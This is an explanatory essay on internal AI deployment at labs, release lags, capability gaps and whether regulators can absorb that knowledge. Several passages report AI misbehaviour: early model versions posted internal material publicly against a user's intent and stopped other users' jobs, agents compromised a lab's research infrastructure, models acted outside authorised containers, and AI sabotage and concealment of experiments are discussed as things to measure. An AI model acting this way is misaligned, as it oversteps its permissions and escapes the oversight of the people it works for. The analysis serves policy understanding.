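# Can regulators and outside institutions absorb capabilities developing inside AI labs?

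## What happens inside AI labs before outsiders see it

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, use new models to work on code, experiments and training data for weeks or months before customers, officials or outside researchers get access. The labs never release some models, and much of what their staff learn from this work stays inside the company. Governments, auditors and ordinary firms have to judge and use AI with later access and less information. A central question of AI governance is now whether they can learn enough to do this well.

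Anthropic's development of Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model it built in early 2026, is well documented. The company first trained the model on internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. It saved copies of the model, called snapshots, at intervals. Early signs of unusual ability made the company cautious, according to its *System Card* (2026), a public document on the model's abilities and risks. For the first time, Anthropic limited a new model to a small testing group for 24 hours before other staff could use it in their coding tools. During that time, researchers and security specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments and found no evidence that the model consistently pursued goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic opened the model to its staff on February 24.

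Staff used the model heavily, often as an agent that worked through tasks on its own, running programs and using tools. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion document, lists research, model training and security among the uses. Testing continued during this period, and the model proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside groups, including some government bodies, also ran tests. In an internal survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. On April 7, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model for general use. It gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only.

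During those six weeks, Anthropic also learned things that its tests had missed. It counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. One version posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's intent. When a researcher asked another version to stop a single evaluation job, it also stopped every other user's similar jobs. The 24-hour review had caught none of the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model under monitoring. Only staff and some outside pilot users could see it.

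A lab can restrict a model in this way, release it or keep it internal, and between April and August 2026 Anthropic did all three. In June it released a new model in two forms. Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 for general use, with added safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It gave a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which had the relevant safeguards lifted. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal system that appeared more powerful than Mythos 5. Staff were using it heavily for coding, agent work and data generation, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models of this kind.

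### The basic terms

All of these were frontier models when they appeared. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was Anthropic's frontier model until Mythos Preview overtook it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Labs keep using their models after they start selling them, so it is more useful to define internal deployment slightly more broadly, as a lab's use of an AI system for its own work, whether or not the lab ever releases the system. The release lag is the time between a model's first serious internal use and its availability to outsiders. It was about six weeks for the partners who received Mythos Preview.

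An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Some evaluations are automated tasks with a score. In others, experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without it. The result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing power testers use to get the model's best performance. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equal to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equal to forty. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard supporting software and 427-fold with an experimental version. A tester who had only the standard software would have placed the model just below the eight-hour mark, although it could pass the forty-hour mark.

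### How internal use differs from public use

Staff and customers may use the same underlying model in very different systems, and the plainest difference is in the safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 certain questions about hacking, biology or chemistry, the software passes those questions to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic accepted that this would catch some legitimate scientific work. Inside the labs, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that a company accepts more risk in return for better performance because the users are its employees and it controls the environment. Contractors' chats also ran without bioweapon filters from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million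 contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and outsiders learned of this from a report that Anthropic published that August.

AI systems used inside labs also have wider permissions than public ones. A chatbot on a public website cannot run code on its maker's servers, but an internal research agent may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, as Kwon and Casper describe. Employees can also rewrite the standing instructions that govern the agent. Mythos Preview could not manage access controls at Anthropic, but Anthropic still judged that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried the company, and that limits on its permissions alone could not rule out any of them.

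Using AI as heavily as a lab does would also be expensive for outsiders. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At $600 a day, 250 working days come to $150,000 per person. Each of the heaviest tenth of users went above $7,000 a day. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An outside firm would have to pay list price for the same use, while a lab runs the models on its own computers.

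Internal systems also change continuously. Customers want a product that behaves consistently, which pushes companies towards numbered versions and announced releases. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems face no comparable pressure, so a lab can keep retraining them and connecting them to other tools. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview several times in response to what staff were seeing. An outsider who tests one snapshot may be describing a system the lab no longer uses.

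Labs sometimes restrict internal use too. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service in which it trains models, then restored it under much tighter restrictions. In August it confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. A lab's staff, like outside users, can temporarily lose access to a model, but the lab decides when that happens and knows the reason.

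### The outside institutions and what they need to know

Much AI safety testing is designed around public release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and the labs' risk controls, compares this to crash-testing cars. That approach suits cars because they mainly endanger the people who buy and use them, but METR argues that powerful AI is different. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and an agent with unintended goals can sabotage research inside the company. Institutions that want to guard against these dangers need information well before release.

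Regulators and legislators need to know which systems exist, what the labs do with them and what has gone wrong. For a product on the market, they can draw on user complaints, independent researchers, journalists and rival firms. They have none of these sources for an internal system, so they depend on what the company tells them, either voluntarily or under the disclosure laws that some jurisdictions have passed. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers (sealed-off computing environments) in the past year.

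Government testing bodies employ technical staff to examine models directly. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Stix and colleagues list counterparts in Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Japan and France. These bodies need early access to the model itself, preferably including a version without safeguards, and enough time and skill to elicit its full ability. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, described CAISI's pre-release tests as voluntary and proposed extending them to earlier stages of development.

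Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work without a government's authority. They need access to a lab's models and to unpublished evidence about how the lab uses and monitors them. Labs supply much of this. METR, for example, acknowledges that companies have given it access and computing credit for its evaluations and research. Some evaluators now work inside the labs as embedded evaluators.

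An audit firm has the narrower job of comparing what a lab did with what a law, a standard or the lab's own policy required. It needs records (approvals, access logs, incident reports) and a requirement precise enough that a lab could fail it.

Companies that want to use AI need to know what a model can do on their own work, what it costs and how it goes wrong. The last is hard to learn from a sales demonstration. Drawing on weeks of its own use, Anthropic urged the first partners given Mythos Preview not to deploy the model where its reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

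### Four meanings of "absorb"

When people ask whether these institutions can absorb what is happening in the labs, they may have any of four abilities in mind.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on AI that automates research. METR reviewed that section in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, using evidence that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material let METR judge a conclusion that an ordinary reader would have to take on trust.

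Understanding a system means knowing enough about why it behaves as it does to predict what it will do in new conditions. This is difficult even for the people who built it. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, its training data and the researchers who trained it, but still failed in its 24-hour review to anticipate what the model would do in long sessions on real company systems.

Using a capability means getting valuable work out of it. That requires access and practical skill, but it doesn't require a theory of how the model works. A software company can use Mythos Preview to find flaws in its own code without judging whether Anthropic's estimate of the model's risks is sound.

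Acting on information means changing a decision because of it, for instance by delaying a release, rewriting a rule or repairing a vulnerable system. Authority matters as much as knowledge here. By July 2026 the US government had some authority. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models both received government approval before wide release, after dealings with agencies that sometimes disagreed with one another. Casar, by contrast, knew exactly what to ask but did not get an answer.

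An institution can succeed at one of these and still fail at the others. For example, a testing body might prove that a model can break into well-defended computers but lack the power to block its release, while an agency with that power might have no staff who can evaluate the proof.

### The worry as an argument

Writers who worry about internal deployment put the case in different ways, but most versions rest on four premises:

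1. Labs use their strongest systems first, before the public, most firms or most officials can.
2. The labs' lead over outsiders is growing.
3. Outsiders cannot learn fast enough to keep up.
4. Oversight of the labs, and the balance of power between the labs and everyone else, depend on how much outsiders learn.

If all four are true, oversight will weaken and power will move towards the labs, even if no lab breaks a law or hides anything it has a duty to disclose. The argument depends on the labs' lead growing faster than outsiders can learn. If the lead stayed constant, outsiders would always be late, but they could learn from each model as it came out and prepare for the next.

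The usual reason to expect a growing lead is that labs apply AI to AI research. Stix and colleagues describe AI researchers as a lab's scarcest and most valuable labour. A lab that automates part of their work can build a better model sooner, and that model can then automate more of the work, so the leading lab tends to extend its lead. The same process gives a lab a motive to sell less. AI Frontiers questions why a lab would give competitors a tool that could speed up its own research.

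Kwon and Casper see a circular problem that regulators cannot easily escape, because they need information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could compel labs to provide it. Lack of expertise is the other obstacle. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, von Knebel argues that regulators who know much less than the companies they regulate are open to capture, in which rules come to serve private interests. Capture can happen through money and job offers, or through culture, when officials start to think of people in the industry as their own group.

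A lab could gain power by using abilities that nobody else knows about. Stix and colleagues fear that a lab could accumulate power undetected until it was able to disrupt democratic institutions. METR gives the more everyday example of image generators, some of which can produce a convincing photograph of any scene when used without their safeguards. People who don't know that such a tool exists are easier to fool because they have less reason to be suspicious of a shocking picture.

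## How far internal systems are ahead of public ones

The internal-external gap is the difference between what a lab's staff and outsiders can do with AI systems and know about them. Part of the gap is the release lag, and part is capability, meaning how much better the lab's internal model performs than the best public one on the same task, with the same tools and budget. Labs can also afford to run more agents for longer. Their staff have more practice and better supporting software, so they may get better work even out of a public model. They also know more about how the model behaves and where it fails.

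A public release can narrow the gap in capability without narrowing the gap in experience. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, customers gained much of the capability that its staff had been using since February, but not the staff's months of practice or the company's records of what had gone wrong.

AI companies also keep their advantage in computing budget after they release a model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary people. The post contains no calculation, but the number is plausible for the heaviest users. A $20 monthly subscription costs about 66 cents a day. At list prices, OpenAI's heaviest internal users each use more than 10,000 times that amount a day, and the median researcher uses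 about 900 times as much. Although no customer can buy an unreleased model, an outside firm with enough money can close this part of the gap.

Outsiders have trouble getting full information about AI labs' internal progress. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version that it was plausible the true figure exceeded 2. Anyone relying on the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the figure was below 2.

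### How long outsiders wait

An early case of a long release lag came in 2025, when an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI Frontiers reported in late August that the model would stay unreleased for months. OpenAI had launched its new flagship model, GPT-5, earlier that month, but customers still could not use the company's best model for mathematics.

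The dates are more exact for Claude Mythos Preview, which reached its first partners 42 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. On June 9, 105 days after that internal use began, everyone else got Fable 5, a model of the same class.

A model that is never released has no release lag, so the useful measure is how long it takes any company to release a model of equal ability. Anthropic's "Model 2", the internal system it described in August, is one such model. Staff were already using it by July 15, the last date the company's report covers. Outsiders can't tell when a public model has matched it unless Anthropic publishes its scores on tests they can also run.

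Between October and December 2026, Anthropic also published several mathematical results that internal models had found. Announcements like these show that a lab has an unreleased model but not when staff began using it, so estimates of the usual lag are vague. AI Frontiers wrote that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend "months" inside the company before release, but gave no average. Four months is a convenient round figure for a calculation and slightly longer than the public waited for Fable 5.

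### What a lag of some months is worth

Converting a release lag into a capability lead requires a measure of capability and its rate of growth. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and used the results to estimate each model's time horizon.

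In August 2025 the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later put the doubling time at roughly four months. By its figures, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve-hour tasks a year later, which is three doublings in twelve months. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

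Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and outsiders get each model *L* months after insiders. Capability doubles *L*/*d* times during that delay, so at any moment insiders' models are 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as outsiders'.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days (partners given Mythos Preview) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 105 days (the public, with Fable 5) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
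| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

If the lag and the doubling time both stay constant, the ratio of the internal time horizon to the public one stays constant too, even as the models improve. With a four-month lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months, insiders might have a model with a 22-hour horizon when the best public model has a 10-hour one. After another 3.6 months, the horizons would be 43 and 20 hours. The difference in hours would have doubled, but the internal horizon would still be 2.2 times the public one, and outsiders would still reach each level four months after insiders.

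The ratio between internal and public capabilities grows only if progress accelerates or the lag before release lengthens. When the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, the ratio produced by a four-month lag rose from 1.5 to 2.2. To hold it at 1.5, labs would have had to cut the lag to about two months. Once the doubling time stops falling, the ratio stops growing too, unless the lag keeps lengthening.

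If the lag stayed the same, doubling the pace of progress would square the ratio, so a lead of 2.2 would become 4.7. Anthropic told investors in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold requires that capabilities improve, or that Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI's own contribution plausibly explains the change. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

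Individual horizons are very uncertain, but the formula uses only the doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had few very long tasks, and often had to estimate how long people would need for them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change would put the four-month lead at a factor of between about 2.0 and 2.4. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR used more skilled people to set the times for harder tasks, the true doubling time might be different.

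It's less clear that time horizons describe real work. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon on real tasks also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated. If capability on real work doubles more slowly, the same lag gives insiders a smaller lead. With a doubling time of a year, internal systems four months ahead would have time horizons only 1.3 times as long as those of public systems.

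METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares people randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The models came out about four months apart, so this roughly shows how much a four-month wait for the newer model slowed an outside researcher in early 2026. The experiment was a pilot on one task with a clear score, and the advantage could be quite different in work where people first have to decide what to try.

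### Whether internal models follow the public trend

The calculation applies the doubling time of public models to internal ones. This works if an internal model is the next public model before its release, but it underestimates the lead if internal models are improving faster than public ones.

Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, was on trend by a public index of AI capability but ahead of trend by Anthropic's own version. The public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is the research group Epoch AI's combination of 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on the trend this index had followed since early 2024. He thinks Anthropic's version probably uses more internal benchmarks. On that version, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7,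 Anthropic's best models had gained about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a public model released after Mythos Preview, was within the margin of error of the trend.

Someone who plots only public models may therefore notice an acceleration late. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the newer internal models rule this out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, with those models included, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR counted all developers. The lower figure matters for outsiders because they can use whichever company's public model is best, so a lab's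 staff have no lead in capability if a rival already sells something as good as their internal model.

### What could track the gap

A lab could let outsiders measure the release lag by publishing the date staff first used each model seriously and the date outsiders first got access. If it also published the model's scores on public tests at the earlier date, outsiders could measure directly how far its internal models were ahead of public ones, without assuming that internal models follow the public trend.

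*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people still oversee it. Several would track parts of the gap between internal and public systems, but none measures the release lag.

Outsiders can collect some of this information without a lab's help. They can test public models on research tasks, such as replicating published papers. They can also run experiments like METR's, which compare people working with different models or compare people, AI systems and mixed teams. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could also estimate how many researchers each lab employs, partly from LinkedIn, and how labs divide their computing power. If a growing share of that power went to running models internally, rather than to training them or serving customers, it would suggest labs were handing more research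 to AI.

Another measure is how much the computing power needed to reach a given test score falls each year. A large, sustained fall would be consistent with AI speeding up research but wouldn't prove it, because better training data or larger training runs can have the same effect.

Most of the remaining measures need the lab's own records. They include:

- how researchers divide their time between doing research and checking AI output;
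- how many pieces of AI-generated work turn out to have defects, and whether anyone had reviewed them;
- how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide what they have done;
- which actions AI systems may take without human approval;
- how much AI contributes to major decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run.

Labs have the least incentive to publish the measures that would be most useful to regulators. Chan and colleagues rate test scores and staff surveys as low in sensitivity because good results help a company advertise and recruit. They rate defects and sabotage attempts as moderately to highly sensitive, and AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive. For some of these, they recommend confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect each company's secrets but would also hide a single lab pulling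 ahead of the others.

Anthropic has published some internal data voluntarily. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% that month, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Anthropic chose which numbers to publish, and outsiders can't check them against the raw data.

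### Reasons to doubt that the gap is widening

The fall in the doubling time is good evidence that each month of lag represents a larger gap in capability than it did in 2025. There is much less evidence that the lag itself is growing. The dated cases are too few to show a trend, and there are reasons to think that labs can't hold models back for long.

Competition for customers encourages labs to release their best models. A lab that holds one back loses sales, and a rival may release something similar first. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and it found a way to sell a Mythos-class model about two months after deciding against general release of the original. But competition can also favour secrecy when a model would speed up a rival's research, and customer demand for the strongest model may be too weak to outweigh that. In *Anthropic Risk Report*,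 Mowshowitz sees the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 as a reason for Anthropic to keep a stronger model internal.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a lab can keep an advantage. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models, so a capability that one lab withholds is likely to become available elsewhere eventually. The lab's lead can still be large in the meantime, because someone who relies on open-weight models has to wait for the lab's release and then for open-weight developers to catch up. If those delays were four and six months, the lab's staff would be ten months ahead of that person. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a lead of almost seven times.

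Some internal models are unfinished or specialised, so their existence is weak evidence of how large the lead is. A lab uses part of the release lag to test a model, correct its behaviour and add safeguards. During that time, staff have a less reliable version than the eventual product, as the incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview showed. The August risk report also described a "Model 1", broadly similar to the Mythos models, which Anthropic didn't expect to use widely even inside the company.

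Model 2 is harder to dismiss. It was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and left out many general skills. An outsider who saw only the index would have thought the lead was small, even though Model 2 was considerably better at the work of building its successors.

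## Absorptive capacity: why learning from others takes prior knowledge

Publishing more about internal AI systems helps outsiders only if they can understand what they read. Researchers have studied a similar problem in manufacturing since the 1970s, when they noticed that firms with their own research and development (R&D) made better use of R&D done elsewhere.

Economists had usually treated R&D as a way to produce new information. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), Cohen and Levinthal argued that R&D also helps a firm learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. They called this ability to learn from others absorptive capacity and developed the idea further in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990).

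Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. Suppose an evaluator reads that a model did twice as well on a coding test when it had experimental supporting software. Its staff recognise the value of this result if they see that their own tests, which use standard software, may have underrated the model. They assimilate it by working out what the software changed and explaining this to the colleagues who design the tests. They apply it by repeating the tests and revising their conclusion. Cohen and Levinthal's original definition requires application "to commercial ends" because they were writing about firms, but a regulator can apply knowledge to a decision.

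### Why learning depends on what people already know

The theory starts from psychology. People remember new ideas by linking them to ones they already have, so someone who knows a subject well learns more from the same material than a beginner does. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than first-time programmers did, partly because they better understood the underlying concepts. Brief exposure is not enough, however. Experiments suggest that people who stop practising one type of problem before mastering it carry little over to the next.

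Institutions are therefore slow to enter an unfamiliar field. An evaluator that has tested several generations of models should find the next one easier to understand, even if many details have changed, while an agency starting from nothing has to learn the vocabulary first. Having staff with varied backgrounds also helps when nobody knows where the next useful finding will come from, because someone is more likely to connect it to something they already know.

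An organisation's absorptive capacity depends on more than what its members can each learn, because the people who acquire knowledge have to pass it to the people who use it. When most staff know little about an outside field, a few people usually follow developments there and translate them into terms their colleagues can use. Cohen and Levinthal call these people gatekeepers. An agency that hires one machine-learning researcher to read the labs' risk reports has a gatekeeper, but the researcher's colleagues still need enough background to follow the explanation. If they are all lawyers without that background, the researcher may understand a report perfectly without changing anything the agency does.

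A single gatekeeper also works badly when a field is changing fast, because it is unclear which part of the organisation will need a new finding. A report that a model can find flaws in web browsers might matter to AI rule-writers, bank supervisors and the agency's own IT staff. In such conditions, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing many staff to outside information.

Organisations can't easily buy this ability, because new technical staff take considerable time to become useful. They have to learn the organisation's procedures and needs, and can learn much of this only by working there. A researcher who moves from an AI lab to a regulator knows how labs train models, but must still learn what sort of evidence the regulator can act on.

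### The model

Cohen and Levinthal assume that a firm gains knowledge from its own research and from whatever it manages to absorb from outside. In symbols, their model is:

*z* = *M* + *g*(*θS* + *T*)

Here *z* is the organisation's knowledge, *M* is its own research and *S* is the research of others, such as competitors. *θ* is the share of *S* that spills out, for instance through publication. *T* is other outside knowledge, such as university research. *g* is the organisation's absorptive capacity, the fraction it absorbs of everything available to it.

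Suppose an evaluator's own research produces 1 unit of knowledge, a lab's produces 100, and there is no other source of knowledge. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If the lab discloses a fifth of its knowledge and the evaluator can absorb a tenth of that, the evaluator has 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 3 units.

| | Lab discloses 20% | Lab discloses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator absorbs 10% | 3 | 5 |
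| Evaluator absorbs 20% | 5 | 9 |

How much outsiders learn depends on disclosure multiplied by their capacity to interpret it. If they start at 2 units of learning, doubling either factor adds 2 units, while doubling both adds 6. A law that forces labs to publish more will therefore accomplish little if nobody outside can interpret the results, and an agency full of experts will learn little from a lab that tells it almost nothing.

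The most important feature of the model is that capacity, *g*, depends on the evaluator's own research, *M*. Continuing the example, suppose capacity is a tenth of that research, so that *g* = 0.1 × *M*. If the evaluator doubles its research from 1 unit to 2, with disclosure at 20%, its knowledge rises from 3 units to 6. One of the three added units comes from the new research and the other two from learning more from the lab. If the evaluator does no research of its own, it ends up with no knowledge, however much the lab discloses.

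The traditional view was that firms do less research when their results leak out, because competitors get the benefit. In this model, leaks also give each firm more to learn from the others, and so a reason to build the capacity to learn it. If the lab in the example disclosed 40%, doubling the evaluator's research would add 5 units of knowledge instead of 3.

How much an organisation's own research helps it learn from others depends on the subject. If outsiders can use the knowledge without any expertise, their own research makes no difference. It matters most when the knowledge is complex, poorly documented or not aimed at the learner's needs, and when each finding builds on earlier ones. It also matters more in a fast-moving field, where an organisation needs a larger staff just to keep up. Frontier AI fits most of this description, and labs write much of their internal documentation for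 their own engineers, not for regulators.

### What the regressions tested

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorptive capacity directly, so they tested a prediction about spending. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on R&D when useful outside knowledge is available, especially when that knowledge is hard to absorb.

Cohen and Levinthal used data on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers, including R&D spending as a percentage of sales from 1975 to 1977. In a separate survey, managers of R&D laboratories had rated on a seven-point scale how relevant eleven scientific fields were to technical progress in their industry. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that firms find it harder to learn from basic sciences such as physics than from applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic researchers don't aim their work at a firm's particular problems.

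The results fitted the prediction. In one version of the analysis, each additional point of relevance for a basic science was associated with R&D spending higher by 0.19% of sales, while each point for an applied science was associated with spending lower by 0.08% of sales. Computer science was the exception among the applied fields, with an effect similar to that of some basic sciences. The proposed explanation was that the field had advanced quickly for two decades, which would make a firm's own research more important for keeping up.

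The analysis of spillovers also gave the theory some support. Protecting research from imitation encouraged R&D more in industries that relied on applied science than in those that relied on basic science, where firms had more to gain from learning. In two of the four industries with enough data to study separately, chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on R&D where more knowledge leaked to competitors, though this result fell just short of statistical significance under one estimation method.

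These regressions show that manufacturers in the 1970s spent money on research as if it helped them learn, but not that the firms that spent more learned more.

Later work comes closer to testing that. Zou, Ertug and George (2018), in *The capacity to innovate*, combined the results of 241 studies and found that absorptive capacity strongly predicted both innovation and the transfer of knowledge between organisations. It was related to profits only through those two outcomes. Among large firms, the bigger ones tended to have less absorptive capacity, and among mature firms, so did the older ones. This goes against the original theory, which implies that capacity builds up as firms gain resources and experience. So an agency can't assume that being large and long-established will help it learn about AI.

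### Lockout

Because knowledge builds on itself, an organisation that stops learning about a fast-moving field may find it very hard to start again. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. An organisation with little absorptive capacity in a field does not notice signs that the field is becoming important, so it sees no reason to invest in building more. If it notices later, catching up costs more than keeping up would have. It may then be rational to stay out, even after major advances.

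A number of firms that made electromechanical calculators left the business when calculators became electronic, which shows how a change in technology can make an industry's existing expertise obsolete. But the regressions did not test lockout, and an example like this doesn't show whether firms left because they failed to learn or for other reasons, such as falling prices.

Lockout bears on the worry that outsiders will never catch up with the labs. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel discuss a model of how countries catch up with the most productive economies, which helps identify what this worry depends on. Suppose a country doesn't innovate but closes a fixed fraction *m* of its productivity gap with the leader each year, while the leader grows at a rate *r*. The model implies that the country settles at *m*/(*m* + *r*) of the leader's level. If both rates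 are 10%, it settles at half. If the leader's growth doubles to 20%, it settles at a third. In both cases the follower ends up growing as fast as the leader, because a larger gap leaves more to copy.

The result is very different if catching up becomes harder as the gap widens. Aghion and Jaravel describe a version in which a country further behind needs more skilled workers to adopt the leader's technology. The fraction *m* then falls as the gap grows, and a country without enough skilled workers can keep falling behind.

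AI probably resembles both versions, depending on what the outsider wants to do. Companies design their products to be easy to use, and a firm that ignored the models of 2024 can still subscribe to a much better one today. Experience still helps, as it did with personal computers, which at first spread fastest among people who had used larger machines. But judging a lab's claims about how it trained a model, or whether its tests would detect sabotage, requires understanding methods that build on years of earlier work, so lockout is a more serious risk for regulators and evaluators than for ordinary users.

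### Refinements and criticism

An organisation can understand something and still fail to use it. Pedota explains in *Minds and machines* that Zahra and George (2002) therefore distinguished potential absorptive capacity, the ability to acquire and assimilate knowledge, from realised absorptive capacity, the ability to transform and exploit it. An agency whose analysts correctly identify a flaw in a lab's risk report has potential capacity, but it has not realised that capacity if their memo never reaches the people who write the rules.

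The two abilities also seem to have different sources. According to research that Zou and colleagues summarise, job rotation and cross-departmental teams mainly improve potential capacity, while close ties among staff mainly improve realised capacity. Hiring more analysts might therefore do little for an agency whose main problem is that its departments don't talk to each other.

Lane and Lubatkin (1998) argued that a firm's ability to learn from another also depends on how similar the two are in knowledge, structure, pay policies and ideas about how to run the business. A government agency differs from an AI lab in nearly all of these respects, so it may learn easily from another regulator but struggle to learn from a lab. An evaluator that knows one lab's tools and habits may also have to start again at the next.

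The concept's popularity has made it vague. Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006), in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, reviewed 289 papers and concluded that researchers treated absorptive capacity as a thing, based on assumptions they rarely examined, and that this had held the field back. The danger is that the reasoning becomes circular, because if the only evidence that an organisation has absorptive capacity is that it learned something, absorptive capacity cannot explain why it learned.

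Song, Gnyawali and colleagues responded by splitting the concept into three parts that researchers can measure separately (*In search of precision in absorptive capacity research*, 2018). Effort is what an organisation invests in building knowledge, the knowledge base is what it already knows, and process is the procedures that spread knowledge inside it. For a testing body, these might be its budget for studying frontier models, its staff's experience with earlier ones, and the route by which a test result reaches a minister.

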